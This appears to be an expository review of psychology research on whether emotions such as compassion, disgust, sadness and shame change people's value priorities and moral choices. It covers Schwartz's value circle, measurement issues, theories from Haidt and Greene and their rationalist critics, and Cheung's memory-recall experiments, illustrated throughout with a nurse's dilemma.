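# Emotion and the Ranking of Values: What Psychology Shows About Affect in Moral Choice, and Whether Machines Can Model It

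## What values, priorities and emotions are, and how they are measured

In psychology, a value is a broad goal, such as honesty, security or equality, that a person uses to judge actions across many situations. Most people hold many values and care about some more than others. A value priority is the importance a person gives to one value relative to the rest. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether emotions such as compassion, anger and disgust change these priorities. Some designers of AI systems have also asked whether a program that weighs values should include something like an emotion.

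Suppose a nurse's close friend has just lost her brother and asks whether he was in pain at the end. The nurse was on the ward that night and knows that he was. She wants to be honest with her friend and to avoid adding to her grief, but she cannot fully do both. Sudden compassion leads her to say that he slept peacefully. Honesty may now matter less to her, or it may matter as much as ever while the truth seems crueller than it did an hour ago. Her ranking of values has changed only in the first case, but an onlooker would hear the same lie in both.

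### Schwartz's circle of values

Much of the research on value priorities draws on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs linked to feeling that people rank by importance and use as standards for choosing and judging. He derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups. These ten values fall into four broader categories.

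| Group | Values and their goals |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature); benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) |
| Conservation | Tradition (respect for inherited customs); conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules); security (safety and stability) |
| Self-enhancement | Power (control over people and resources); achievement (success by social standards) |
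| Openness to change | Stimulation (novelty and challenge); self-direction (independent thought and action) |
| Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism (pleasure for oneself) |

Schwartz arranges these values in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, while opposite values tend to conflict because acting on one has consequences that work against the other. Self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement, and openness to change is opposite conservation. In an example from Schwartz's *Basic Human Values*, a person who pursues her own success will often have to pass over someone who needs her help. Similarly, a person who seeks novelty will weaken old customs. People can hold two opposed values, but they rarely serve both in a single act. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations.

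Most of that evidence consists of correlations between people's answers. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, tested experimentally whether changing how people rank the values on one side of the circle also changes how they rank those on the opposite side. They asked students at Cardiff University to rank 16 values, then showed most of them a made-up average ranking for the university, in which one of the four groups of values held the top four places. These students compared the ranking with their own and explained in writing why their peers cared about those values. Finally, the students ranked 16 other values. Among those who had read that their peers put self-transcendence first, self-transcendence values rose by an average of 2.34 places and self-enhancement values fell by 2.60. Openness and conservation values did not move significantly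 more than they did in a control group.

When some values rise in a ranking, others must fall. But that does not explain why almost all of the fall was in the opposite group, and neither do the made-up averages, which ranked that group about as low as the unrelated ones. This is good evidence for the circular arrangement of values. It is weaker evidence about emotion, because information about peers prompted the change and the students gave their second ranking in the same session.

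The nurse's dilemma does not fit neatly into Schwartz's circle, because "honest" and "helpful" are both in the benevolence segment. If compassion made honesty less important to her and helpfulness more important by the same amount, her average benevolence score would not change. A researcher who looked only at the ten value scores would miss the shift.

### Measuring priorities

Schwartz developed two main kinds of questionnaire. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate about 57 abstract terms, each with a short explanation, as guiding principles in their lives, from 7 ("of supreme importance") through 0 ("not important") to −1 ("opposed to my values"). The Portrait Values Questionnaire suits children and people without much training in abstract thinking. It describes people for whom something matters, and respondents mark how much each person is like them. For example, being like a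 man who wants a lot of money and expensive things counts towards the respondent's score for power. In both questionnaires, the score for a value is the average of the answers to its items.

These scores contain a good deal of noise. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports how well the items for a single value agree, on an index where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average is 0.61 for the Value Survey, 0.64 for the 40-item portrait version and 0.77 for the newest version. If an emotion shifted a priority slightly, the change could easily go undetected on the older instruments. The questionnaires also leave out context on purpose, because they are designed to measure priorities that hold across situations. Schwartz accepts that a person's priorities in a particular situation may vary around these general ones, so compassion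 could change what the nurse puts first that evening without changing her questionnaire answers a week later.

Before analysing the answers, researchers usually centre them by subtracting each person's average rating across all the values from that person's rating of each value. Suppose one person rates security 5 on a six-point scale and averages 5 over all ten values, while another rates security 4 and averages 3. The first person's raw rating is higher, but after centring the first person scores 0 and the second scores +1, because security is an average priority for the first and an above-average one for the second. Schwartz argues that relative scores matter because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and that some people use the high end of any scale. The German social science institute GESIS also recommends centred scores for comparing priorities.

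Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that a person's average rating may carry real information. Someone who rates everything low may be less guided by values in general, and centring erases that difference. Centring can also change the results a great deal. In a review they cite of 60 studies on values and personality, power values correlated with agreeableness at −0.57 where researchers had centred the scores and at −0.25 where they had not. A small simulation in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values* (ipsatization is the technical term for adjustments such as centring) suggests that bias can arise with or without centring, depending on how the values correlate.

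Centring has both an advantage and a drawback for research on emotion. If compassion made a person rate every value one point higher, centring would correctly show no change in her priorities. But if it raised only her rating of benevolence by one point, the centred score for benevolence would rise by 0.9 and each of the other nine would fall by 0.1, although she had not changed her mind about any of those nine. A reported drop in a competing value is therefore stronger evidence that a person values it less when the raw rating also dropped.

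### Affect, emotion and appraisal

Affect is the general term for feeling states, which researchers describe by valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). A mood is a lasting state without a definite object, as when someone feels low all day about nothing in particular. An emotion is shorter and is about something, such as anger at an insult, and it brings bodily changes and an urge to act.

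Fear and anger are both unpleasant, excited states, so they have much the same valence and arousal. They differ in appraisal, a person's reading of what a situation means for her. *From values to emotions* (Conte, Hahnel and Brosch, 2023) builds on the work of the psychologist Richard Lazarus, who divided appraisal into two parts. Primary appraisal concerns the stakes. The more an event bears on a person's goals, the stronger the emotion. The emotion is pleasant if the event helps those goals and unpleasant if it harms them, and the kind of goal helps to separate, say, anger from guilt. Secondary appraisal concerns blame, the person's ability to cope, and how she expects things to turn out. Because appraisals differ so much among unpleasant emotions, valence alone may predict little. Lerner and Dorison review theories in which two emotions of the same valence can push a decision in opposite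 directions.

On this account, values help cause emotions. Conte and colleagues tested this with students at the University of Geneva, who first rated how important the protection of nature was to them. About six weeks later, 116 of them rated their reactions to fifty pictures while electrodes on two fingers recorded skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal. Students who cared more about nature reported stronger reactions to unpleasant pictures of the environment, such as a polluted beach, but not to other unpleasant pictures, such as a dirty room. Skin conductance differed with students' values when pleasant nature pictures were compared with other pleasant pictures, but not when the polluted scenes were compared with the dirty rooms. The researchers suspected that the mismatch came from their rating scale, which ran from "very relaxing" to "very exciting". In a second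 experiment, 211 students used a plainer scale of intensity, and the link appeared in self-reports for both pleasant and unpleasant nature pictures, though the links in both experiments were small.

This effect makes the reverse effect harder to study. If people who often feel compassion also rank benevolence highly, their compassion may have raised the ranking, or the ranking may have produced the compassion, and a correlation cannot show which.

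### Producing an emotion in the laboratory

Experimenters get around the difficulty by inducing the emotion in a randomly chosen half of the participants. An integral emotion comes from the decision or act that a person is judging, like the nurse's compassion for her friend. An incidental emotion comes from something unrelated, such as a sad film she saw that afternoon. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) reviews research on both. Incidental emotions make it easier to isolate the effect of the feeling. The film gives the nurse no information about her friend, so if it changes her answer, the feeling must have caused the change. With an integral emotion, the facts that arouse the feeling are usually also reasons for the choice. But experiments with incidental emotions are less realistic, because most of the emotions that people feel in moral conflicts are integral.

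Experimenters commonly induce an emotion with film clips, showing one group a distressing scene and the other a dull one. They also release a foul smell while participants fill in a questionnaire, or ask participants to write for several minutes about an event that made them angry while a control group writes about an ordinary day. Recalled events tend to arouse real feeling, but they also prompt other thoughts. Someone who writes about a betrayal thinks about the value of loyalty as well as feeling angry, and either could affect what she does next. A smell prompts fewer such thoughts, though participants may notice it and guess its purpose.

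To check that the induction worked, experimenters ask participants how strongly they feel the intended emotion and compare the groups. Careful experimenters also ask about other emotions, since a film chosen for disgust may also make people angry. Asking before the moral task can draw attention to the feeling and its source, but by the end of the task the feeling may have faded. Skin conductance can be measured without asking, but it registers arousal and so cannot by itself distinguish disgust from fear. Some checks take place before the experiment. Conte and colleagues, for example, had 63 people who were not participants rate their pictures, and matched the picture categories for arousal. If a check fails, a null result is weak evidence about the effect of emotion, because the participants may not have felt any.

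### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

After inducing an emotion, researchers measure one of several things. They may measure the stated importance of a value, for example by asking participants how important honesty is to them. They may measure moral judgement by describing somebody who lied to a grieving friend and asking how wrong that was. Or they may measure choice under conflict by putting participants in a situation where honesty and kindness conflict and recording what they do.

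The nurse could change on any one of these and stay the same on the others. She might rate honesty as supremely important both before and after lying. She might judge another nurse's lie less harshly because she now pictures the friend's distress more vividly, while still ranking honesty as high as before. An irritable person may judge everything more harshly, so her harshness is not evidence of which value she puts first.

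People's ratings of their values are related to their choices. In an experiment that Schwartz describes, 90 participants filled in the Value Survey and then divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. Cooperating meant giving up the equivalent of 0.2 euros so that the other person would receive 0.8. Of those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. In each of the other three combinations of high and low ratings, between 35% and 43% did, so most people who rated benevolence high did not cooperate if they also rated power high. But the correlation between benevolence and cooperation was only 0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in choices, and the stakes were tiny.

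People's choices can also change when nobody has tried to change their values. Maio and colleagues found that participants gave an experimenter more help, and did worse at a puzzle, after a task that brought benevolence values to mind. A task that brought achievement values to mind had the opposite effects. Most likely, each task made one value easier to think of at that moment. An emotion could work in the same way, and an experimenter who saw only the helping might wrongly conclude that participants had changed how they rank their values.

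### Effect sizes, meta-analysis and publication bias

An effect size expresses how far apart two groups are. The usual measure, d, is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around the average; g is d corrected for small samples. If people in a smelly room rate a lie 6.4 for wrongness on average, people in a fresh room rate it 6.0, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When d is 0.2, a randomly chosen person from the first group would give a harsher rating than one from the second about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the smell had no effect and about 71% if d were 0.8.

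A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many studies, giving more weight to the more precise studies, which are usually the larger ones. It also measures how much the results vary between studies, because an average of 0.3 could come from modest effects in every study or from a mixture of large effects and none.

The average is only as reliable as the set of studies behind it. Publication bias arises when journals print positive results more often than null ones, or when researchers leave null results unpublished. Small experiments make the resulting exaggeration worse. With 20 people in each group, a difference must reach a d of about 0.64 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so if the true effect is 0.2, every such study that passes will exaggerate it at least threefold. Detecting an effect of 0.2 reliably takes nearly 400 people per group. Analysts therefore search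 for unpublished studies and check whether small published studies report larger effects than big ones. They can also correct statistically for missing results, but the corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, and different corrections can give quite different answers for the same literature.

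## Theories of how emotion could affect moral choice

Compassion could change the nurse's answer in several ways, and a little arithmetic makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose that she scores each option by taking every value at stake, multiplying its weight by how well the option serves it, and adding up the results:

score of an option = sum of (weight of each value × how well the option serves it)

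The weights represent her value priorities, and here they add up to 1. The model can be useful even if people don't do this sum consciously. It is also somewhat similar to an account from brain research. Greene and Young (2020) treat representations of value as central to moral cognition, and describe other systems, which handle rules, goals and other people's mental states, as adjusting those representations.

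### The nurse's choice as a sum

In an illustrative example on a scale from 0 to 10, telling the truth scores 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, while staying silent when the friend asks scores 2 for honesty and 8 for kindness. If both values have a weight of 0.5, telling the truth totals 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 and silence totals 1 + 4 = 5.0, so the nurse tells the truth. Compassion could reverse this choice in three ways.

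| What compassion changes | Telling the truth | Withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Weight: honesty falls to 0.4 and kindness rises to 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Appraisal: the truth looks crueller, so its kindness score falls from 3 to 1 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Response tendency: a reluctance to act takes 1 point off speaking | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Only the change of weight changes the priority of the values, since the other two changes leave both weights at 0.5. The scores are also close enough that small changes can reverse the choice. Silence scores higher if the weight of honesty drops below about 0.45, the kindness score of the truth drops below 2, or reluctance subtracts more than half a point.

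Changing the case could help a researcher identify a reluctance to act. Suppose the brother's medical notes lie open on the table, and the nurse has to close them to stop her friend from reading them. Withholding the truth now requires action, so a reluctance to act lowers its score to 4.0 while the truth stays at 5.5. The nurse leaves the notes open, and her friend finds out. If emotion instead changed the weights or the appraisal, the nurse would still close the notes.

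Distinguishing a change in weight from a change in appraisal is harder. The researcher could ask the nurse to rate how cruel the truth would be, before and after she feels compassion. If her rating stays the same but her choice changes, a change in weight is the more likely explanation. The researcher could also test a second conflict between honesty and kindness, such as a colleague asking what she thought of his dull speech. A change in weight should affect that answer too. But compassion might also make the truth about the speech seem more cruel, so the researcher would need ratings there as well.

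An emotion can also make people's judgements more extreme without changing their choices. If it multiplied every score by 1.2, telling the truth would score 6.6 and staying silent 6.0, so telling the truth would still rank first.

A fourth possibility is that the emotion follows the judgement and plays no part in producing it. The nurse decides to say nothing, and her compassion is a result of that decision. Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, separate three claims of increasing strength: that emotions follow from moral judgements, that emotions amplify those judgements, and that emotions can turn a morally neutral act into a moral matter. They consider the first the least controversial, since even sceptics accept that seeing a wrong can make people angry.

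One experiment they describe, by Edward Royzman and colleagues, shows how difficult it is to establish whether disgust or the moral judgement comes first. Participants read about either consensual sex between siblings or sex between unrelated people who had grown up together. Those who read about the siblings reported more disgust, nausea and loss of appetite, and judged the act more wrong. Royzman's group concluded that thinking about the forbidden act had brought on the nausea. Avramova and Inbar point out that the finding fits equally well with disgust being a source of the judgement. The experimenters varied the story, which could have produced the disgust and the judgement in either order.

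The weighing model also does not fit every moral choice. A person who believes lying is always forbidden will not trade honesty for any amount of kindness, and a person who judges instantly may not have weighed anything.

### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, proposes the social intuitionist model of moral judgement. In this model, people usually judge by intuition first and reason later, when someone asks them for a justification. Haidt defines a moral intuition as a judgement that appears suddenly in the mind, already felt as good or bad, without any awareness of having searched for evidence or weighed it. He was arguing against a tradition led by Lawrence Kohlberg, who presented people with dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and held that conscious reasoning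 produces their moral judgements.

Haidt's best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say the pair will suffer, although the story rules that out. Many end up saying they cannot explain why it is wrong but know that it is, which he calls moral dumbfounding. In earlier research with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, he had presented Americans and Brazilians with similar stories, including one about eating a dead pet dog. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, but they usually still condemned the act. Their answers about how much it would bother them to watch predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did.

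That correlation is weaker evidence than it may appear. People who think an act is wrong are generally bothered by watching it, so the judgment could easily cause the feeling.

Haidt's model has six links, four of which are more common than the other two. First, an intuition produces a judgement. Second, the person looks for reasons to support it. Third, the person offers those reasons to other people, who change their minds only if the reasons set off new intuitions in them. Fourth, people drift towards their friends' judgements without hearing any reasons. The other two links operate within one person. A person may override an intuition by logic alone, mainly when the intuition is weak and they have attention to spare. Private reflection may also arouse a second intuition that opposes the first, typically when someone imagines being in another person's place.

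The nurse could be an example of private reflection. Her first impulse is to answer honestly, but then she imagines hearing the answer as her friend would. According to Haidt, people in her position either follow the stronger intuition or use a rule to choose between the two. If she follows the stronger one, her choice shows which feeling was stronger that evening, but it doesn't by itself show that her general priorities had changed.

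Haidt's argument also makes it harder to use ratings to detect a change of appraisal. Elliot Turiel and colleagues had found that people who believed life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and they took the belief to be the reason. Haidt replies that the opposition could equally have produced the belief. Similarly, the nurse might call the truth cruel because she has already decided not to tell it. A researcher would therefore want to collect her rating before she knew she had to choose.

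Haidt's model would be undermined if people regularly reasoned themselves out of strong initial judgments on their own. Occasional cases do not refute it because Haidt allows for them, though he does not specify how rare they should be. He also warns against equating intuition with emotion. He considers both to be forms of cognition, so showing that people judge quickly would not show that disgust or compassion caused their judgments.

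### Two processes in conflict

The psychologist Joshua Greene gives emotion a narrower role. His theory grew out of two puzzles about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workmen. In one, a bystander can throw a switch to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one man. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept throwing the switch and reject pushing the stranger, although each act kills one person and saves five.

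Greene's explanation is a dual-process theory. Controlled reasoning tends to produce utilitarian judgements, which approve a harmful act if it has the best overall consequences. Automatic emotional responses tend to produce deontological judgements, which treat some acts as wrong even when they would do more good than harm. In the weighing model, reasoning counts the lives while emotion takes a large number of points off the act of pushing. This looks most like a change of response tendency. It could also be a sign of how much weight people give to the value of not harming others, in which case the emotion would express a priority they already had. (Another psychologist, Fiery Cushman, traces such aversions to learning.)

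Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2007), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, tested the theory's claim that utilitarian judgements need controlled reasoning. Participants judged dilemmas while doing a second task that used up attention. If the claim is right, the second task should interfere only with utilitarian judgements. It slowed only those judgements, but did not make them less common. The experiment went beyond earlier brain imaging, which reveals only correlations, as Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains. But because it manipulated attention rather than emotion, it could not show that emotion causes deontological judgements.

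Jonathan McGuire and colleagues later reanalysed the reaction times that had first supported Greene's theory. In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (2009), Greene accepted that they had overturned his interpretation of those data. In a later commentary, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, he also grants that dilemmas of this type do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks, mainly because of studies of patients with brain damage, that they bring separate emotional and rational responses into conflict. This version of the theory no longer depends on speed, but it would fail if the two responses could not be separated, for instance if whatever weakened the emotional response weakened the calculation of consequences equally.

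The philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *On the Wrong Track* (2012) that Greene misreads the evidence by tying automatic processes to deontological judgements and controlled processes to utilitarian ones. Brain imaging by Kahane and others suggests that the important difference is between intuitive and counterintuitive judgements. In the nurse's dilemma, for example, many people would find it easy to stay silent out of mercy and harder to follow a rule of honesty. The nurse's feelings would then favour the better consequences, while control would favour the rule. If such cases are common, emotion does not generally push people towards rules, and researchers cannot infer from a rule-based choice that emotion produced it.

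### The rationalist reply

In both Haidt's and Greene's theories, emotion helps produce moral judgements. Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser (2009), in *The role of emotion in moral psychology*, argue that the evidence does not show that emotion is necessary for moral judgement. They trace moral judgement to how people work out who caused what, and with what intention. Emotion often comes after this and helps move people to act.

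The philosopher Joshua May (2018) develops the case in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*. He defines reasoning as forming new beliefs on the basis of old ones, which can happen quickly and unconsciously. For example, a parent may suddenly conclude that a son is on drugs without being able to list the clues. Haidt reserves the word "reasoning" for conscious thought, so some of what he counts as intuition is reasoning in May's sense, and that part of the dispute is about definitions.

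May also cites experiments in which researchers changed one fact in a short story and compared people's moral judgments. People condemn a woman much less for poisoning a colleague's coffee if she mistook the poison for sugar. They judge killing an enemy more harshly than letting him die. They also notice broken rules in dilemmas that are not emotionally charged. May takes this as evidence that people apply principles they may be unable to state, much as native speakers recognise an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks. He explains moral dumbfounding the same way, and adds that participants may not have believed the taboo acts were harmless.

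According to May, evidence for the opposing view would have to show a feeling moving people from one moral verdict to another by itself, without help from any morally relevant belief. Anger at a thief doesn't qualify, because it comes with the thought that he had no right to the wallet. That leaves incidental emotions, which are unrelated to the act being judged. May thinks the results on these are weak so far, because even disgust, which has been studied heavily, has barely shifted severity ratings.

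If an effect does turn up, rationalists have other ways to explain it. The lecture notes *Does emotion influence moral judgment or merely motivate morally relevant action?* discuss a passage in which Huebner and colleagues suggest that an induced emotion may change how participants interpret the story or the question. It may also act as a "gain", like a volume control, on a wrong they have already recognised. Both suggestions are reasonable, but together they could accommodate almost any positive result. To test them, experimenters have to measure how participants understood the story as well as how they judged it. They also need to include some acts that are not wrong at all, because a gain should not change judgments of those acts.

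Some of this debate has little to do with how people rank values. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that emotion is part of what a moral judgement is, from a weak one, that emotion can influence an opinion. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, argues that the strong hypothesis would not follow even if emotions were necessary for moral judgement and, in a weak sense, sufficient for it. The nurse's ranking of values could stay the same on either view. May, for example, accepts that emotions direct attention to relevant facts. If compassion made the nurse notice how much her friend would suffer, her appraisal would change, and a rationalist could welcome that.

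### Feelings as evidence, and appraisals that carry over

Two further theories, neither originally about morality, describe how feelings might influence judgement. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz proposed that people use their feelings as information. When asked to evaluate something, they consider how they feel about it, and they may mistake a feeling caused by something else for a reaction to it. A nurse who is still low after a sad film might take her mood as a sign that telling the truth would be terrible, even though she values honesty as much as before.

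Schwarz's account predicts that the effect should shrink or disappear once people realise where the feeling came from. In 1983 he and Gerald Clore reported telephone interviews in which people described themselves as more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference went away when the interviewer began by mentioning the weather. Later studies with far larger samples have found little or no effect of weather on life satisfaction, which casts doubt on this well-known result. The prediction still helps in interpreting experiments on emotion. If a foul smell made moral judgements harsher even in people who knew that the smell had caused their disgust, some other mechanism would have to be at work. The prediction also gives experimenters a reason to ask about feelings only after the moral task.

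In its simplest form, the theory treats every unpleasant feeling as a sign that whatever a person is judging is bad. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed the appraisal-tendency framework in 2000 to explain why fear and anger, though both unpleasant, can have opposite effects. Anger goes with certainty and blaming another person, while fear goes with uncertainty and a lack of control. They suggest that an emotion inclines people to interpret the next situation in the same way, even if it is unrelated to what caused the emotion.

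Suppose two people read about a patient who received the wrong dose of a drug. One is angry about a parking fine and the other is frightened by a medical test. The angry reader should be quicker to see a careless nurse who deserves punishment, while the frightened reader should be more inclined to see a dangerous hospital and want more checks. On Lerner and Keltner's account, the emotions changed how the readers saw the case, and both may still rank justice and security exactly as before. An observer might nevertheless conclude that anger had raised the priority of justice and fear the priority of security.

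If the framework is right, anger and fear of equal strength should affect judgements of blame differently, and differences in appraisal should explain why. If angry participants recommended harsher punishment without seeing the nurse as any more responsible, anger would have had an effect, but not through the proposed mechanism. Experiments that compare one emotion with a neutral state cannot test the framework properly, because any unpleasant feeling might have had the same effect.

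### Whether each emotion has its own moral domain

Some psychologists match particular emotions to particular kinds of wrong. The CAD hypothesis, which Paul Rozin, Haidt and two colleagues published in 1999, links contempt, anger and disgust to three moral codes that the anthropologist Richard Shweder had described. Violations of community, such as burning the national flag, should arouse contempt; violations of autonomy, or individual rights, such as stealing a purse, should arouse anger; and violations of divinity, or purity, such as incest, should arouse disgust. If each emotion also influenced judgements about the matching kind of wrong, disgust would make people stricter about purity in particular, and a theory of emotion and values could assign each emotion its own value.

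Rozin's group asked participants to match violations with a word or a facial expression. Participants chose "disgust" for 79% of divinity violations, but "anger" for only 58% of autonomy violations and "contempt" for another 28%. They had to pick a single emotion, so someone who felt both angry and disgusted could not report both. When researchers allow people to report several emotions, ratings of anger and disgust tend to rise together.

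Contempt is the least well-supported part of the scheme. The handbook chapter *Moral Emotions* (2025) concludes that it may not be a distinct emotion. Contempt often overlaps with anger and disgust, violations in several domains provoke it, and English speakers do not always understand the word.

Evidence on the other two emotions, anger and disgust, is mixed. Avramova and Inbar describe studies of facial muscles in which stories about harm produced signs of anger, while stories about impurity and unfairness both produced signs of disgust. If unfairness belongs with violations of other people's rights, it should have produced anger. Unfair treatment in a bargaining game also produced much the same facial response as an unpleasant drink. However, the two emotions do differ, since learning that an offender acted unknowingly reduces people's anger but not their disgust.

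Constructionists hold that people form both emotions and moral judgements from the same general ingredients, chiefly pleasant or unpleasant arousal and the concepts that a situation brings to mind. Unpleasant agitation becomes fear when a person is thinking about danger, and anger when she is thinking about an offence. Constructionists therefore reject the idea that each emotion has a fixed link to one kind of moral concern. *How to think about emotion and morality* describes such links as "arrows", each running from a specialised mechanism to a single experience, and proposes overlapping "circles" instead. It argues that people condemn an act when they perceive a broken norm and a harm and also feel bad about it. Disgust and purity may then go together because both involve ideas about bodies and contamination, without any special mechanism to connect them.

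The strongest apparent evidence against this view comes from Elizabeth Horberg and colleagues. Avramova and Inbar report that disgust led to harsher judgements of impurity and anger to harsher judgements of injustice, and that neither emotion affected judgements outside its domain. But the experimenters used short stories to arouse the emotions, and a disgusting story brings contamination to mind as well as causing disgust. Avramova and Inbar also describe the result as a change in the importance of moral concerns, although the experiments found a change in the severity of judgements. A person may judge an impure act more harshly because purity matters more to her or because the act seems filthier.

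A better test would arouse anger and disgust that are equally unpleasant and intense, using material unrelated to the acts participants then judge. Participants would judge several kinds of wrong and could report as many emotions as they liked. If disgust affected only judgements of purity, that would be strong evidence against constructionism. Roughly equal effects of both emotions on every kind of judgement would be evidence against the view that each emotion governs its own moral domain.

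## Experiments on how people rank and trade values

The simplest way to test whether an emotion changes people's priorities is to arouse it in some of them and then ask everyone how important various values are. Few researchers have done this, since most experiments on emotion and morality measure how wrong people think an act is. *The Motivational and Emotional Dynamics of Social Values* (Cheung, 2010), a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, reported six experiments that asked about values, with 559 students in all. They are the most direct evidence on priorities, but the evidence is weak because the groups were small and several results were borderline.

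### Remembering a death, a wrong or a failure

In each experiment, some students wrote about an event that had made them feel intensely sad, disgusted or ashamed, while a control group wrote about an ordinary school day. All the students then filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, answering on a scale from 1 to 7. Cheung combined the answers into the four groups of Schwartz's circle and adjusted the scores for each student's average rating of all the values, which has much the same effect as centring.

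In the first experiment on each emotion, the students chose their own memories. Taken together, the sad memories made no significant difference to any of the four groups of values. Cheung then sorted them by content. Fifteen students had written about a death and eleven about a personal failure, such as a bad exam result. Those who wrote about a death scored higher than the control group on self-transcendence values (4.74 against 4.32) and lower on self-enhancement values (3.93 against 4.34). Those who wrote about a failure scored almost exactly the same as the control group.

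Disgust produced a similar split. Twenty students recalled somebody's immoral behaviour, such as terrorism or a carer's failure to help an old woman in hospital, and nine recalled something dirty, such as strong body odour. The twenty scored higher than the control group on self-transcendence and lower on self-enhancement, while the nine scored higher on conservation.

One weakness of these comparisons is that a student who thinks of terrorists when asked about disgust may already have different values from one who thinks of body odour. Cheung therefore ran a second experiment on each emotion and assigned the type of memory at random. The table gives the adjusted average scores.

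| Memories compared | Values | Death or moral wrong | Failure or poor hygiene | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness at a death or at a failure (96 students) | Self-transcendence | 4.55 | 4.28 | 4.33 |
| | Self-enhancement | 3.84 | 4.27 | 4.19 |
| Disgust at immorality or at poor hygiene (156 students) | Self-transcendence | 4.67 | 4.45 | 4.49 |
| | Self-enhancement | 3.95 | 4.13 | 4.26 |
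| Shame at breaking a norm or at a poor performance (54 "pro-self" students) | Conservation | 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.31 |
| | Openness to change | 4.31 | 4.64 | 4.77 |

The sadness results held up best. The type of memory explained about 9% of the remaining variation in self-enhancement scores and 7% in self-transcendence scores. If the three groups were equal in size, remembering a death shifted each score by a little over half a standard deviation compared with the control group. But with about 32 students in each group, a much smaller difference would not have been statistically significant, so the true effect may well be smaller.

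For disgust, the corresponding figures were 4% and 3%, and the differences in self-transcendence were not significant overall. Students who recalled immorality scored significantly lower on self-enhancement than the control group, but not significantly lower than students who recalled poor hygiene. The results therefore don't show that moral disgust and hygiene disgust affect self-enhancement values differently. The earlier rise in conservation values after memories of dirt did not recur.

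The shame results are the hardest to interpret. In the first shame experiment, students who recalled breaking a moral or social norm rated openness to change lower than the control group did, but the rise in conservation was not significant. In the second, Cheung first asked students to divide points between themselves and a stranger, and used their choices to class them as pro-social or pro-self. Moral shame raised conservation values only among the pro-self students, of whom there were about 18 in each group. Shame at a poor performance also seemed to raise these values a little, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of moral shame. Among the 80 pro-social students, conservation scores were slightly but not significantly lower after moral shame than in the control group. These results do not clearly support Cheung's summary that moral shame raises conservation values but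 performance shame does not.

The adjustment for average ratings does not explain the sadness results well, though it could have created some of the opposing movements. After memories of a death, self-enhancement fell by 0.35 compared with the control group, while openness rose by 0.16 and conservation hardly changed. If the adjustment had caused the fall, all three should have dropped. The fall in self-enhancement alone fits Schwartz's circle, in which self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence.

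The second shame experiment also measured behaviour. Students read arguments for and against either wind power or public surveillance. After the shame task and the values questionnaire, the experimenter leafed through a booklet in front of them, showing the opinions of 24 invented participants, most of whom favoured the same side. The students then wrote down their own opinions in private. On a scale from −3 to +3, opinions in the control group averaged 2.08 points from the majority view, compared with 1.38 after moral shame and 1.46 after performance shame.

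Shame made students conform more, but a change in values can explain only part of this. Across the moral-shame and control groups, pro-self students who rated openness lower and conservation higher also conformed more, as one would expect if shame changed their values and their values changed their behaviour. But performance shame increased conformity nearly as much, and among pro-self students in that group, conformity was not significantly linked to values. The effect of shame on conformity also did not differ significantly between pro-self and pro-social students, although only the pro-self students had changed their ratings.

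### Whether the feeling or the memory did the work

Recalling an event prompts thoughts as well as feelings, so the thoughts may explain the result instead. Thinking about a dead grandmother or the victims of terrorists may have made helping people seem more important, while the emotion only accompanied those thoughts.

Other experiments in the thesis make the explanation plausible. In one, Cheung brought values to students' minds without trying to arouse any emotion, then gave them 48 quiz questions and asked which answers they wanted to know more about. Students who had been thinking about self-direction wanted to know more about 46% of the questions they could not answer, compared with 24% for students who had been thinking about security. The control group, at 36%, did not differ significantly from either. If thinking about a value can change how curious people are, it could presumably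 also change how they fill in a questionnaire about values a minute later.

The strength of the feeling did not predict the ratings, which is another reason to doubt its role, though a weak one. Students who felt sadder while remembering a death did not rate self-transcendence higher than those who felt less sad, and Cheung found no such link for disgust or shame either. But the analysis in the first sadness experiment covered only 15 people, and with so few a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant. The students also rated their values only once, after the writing task, so the ratings would not show whether someone who felt very sad had changed a good deal from a low starting point.

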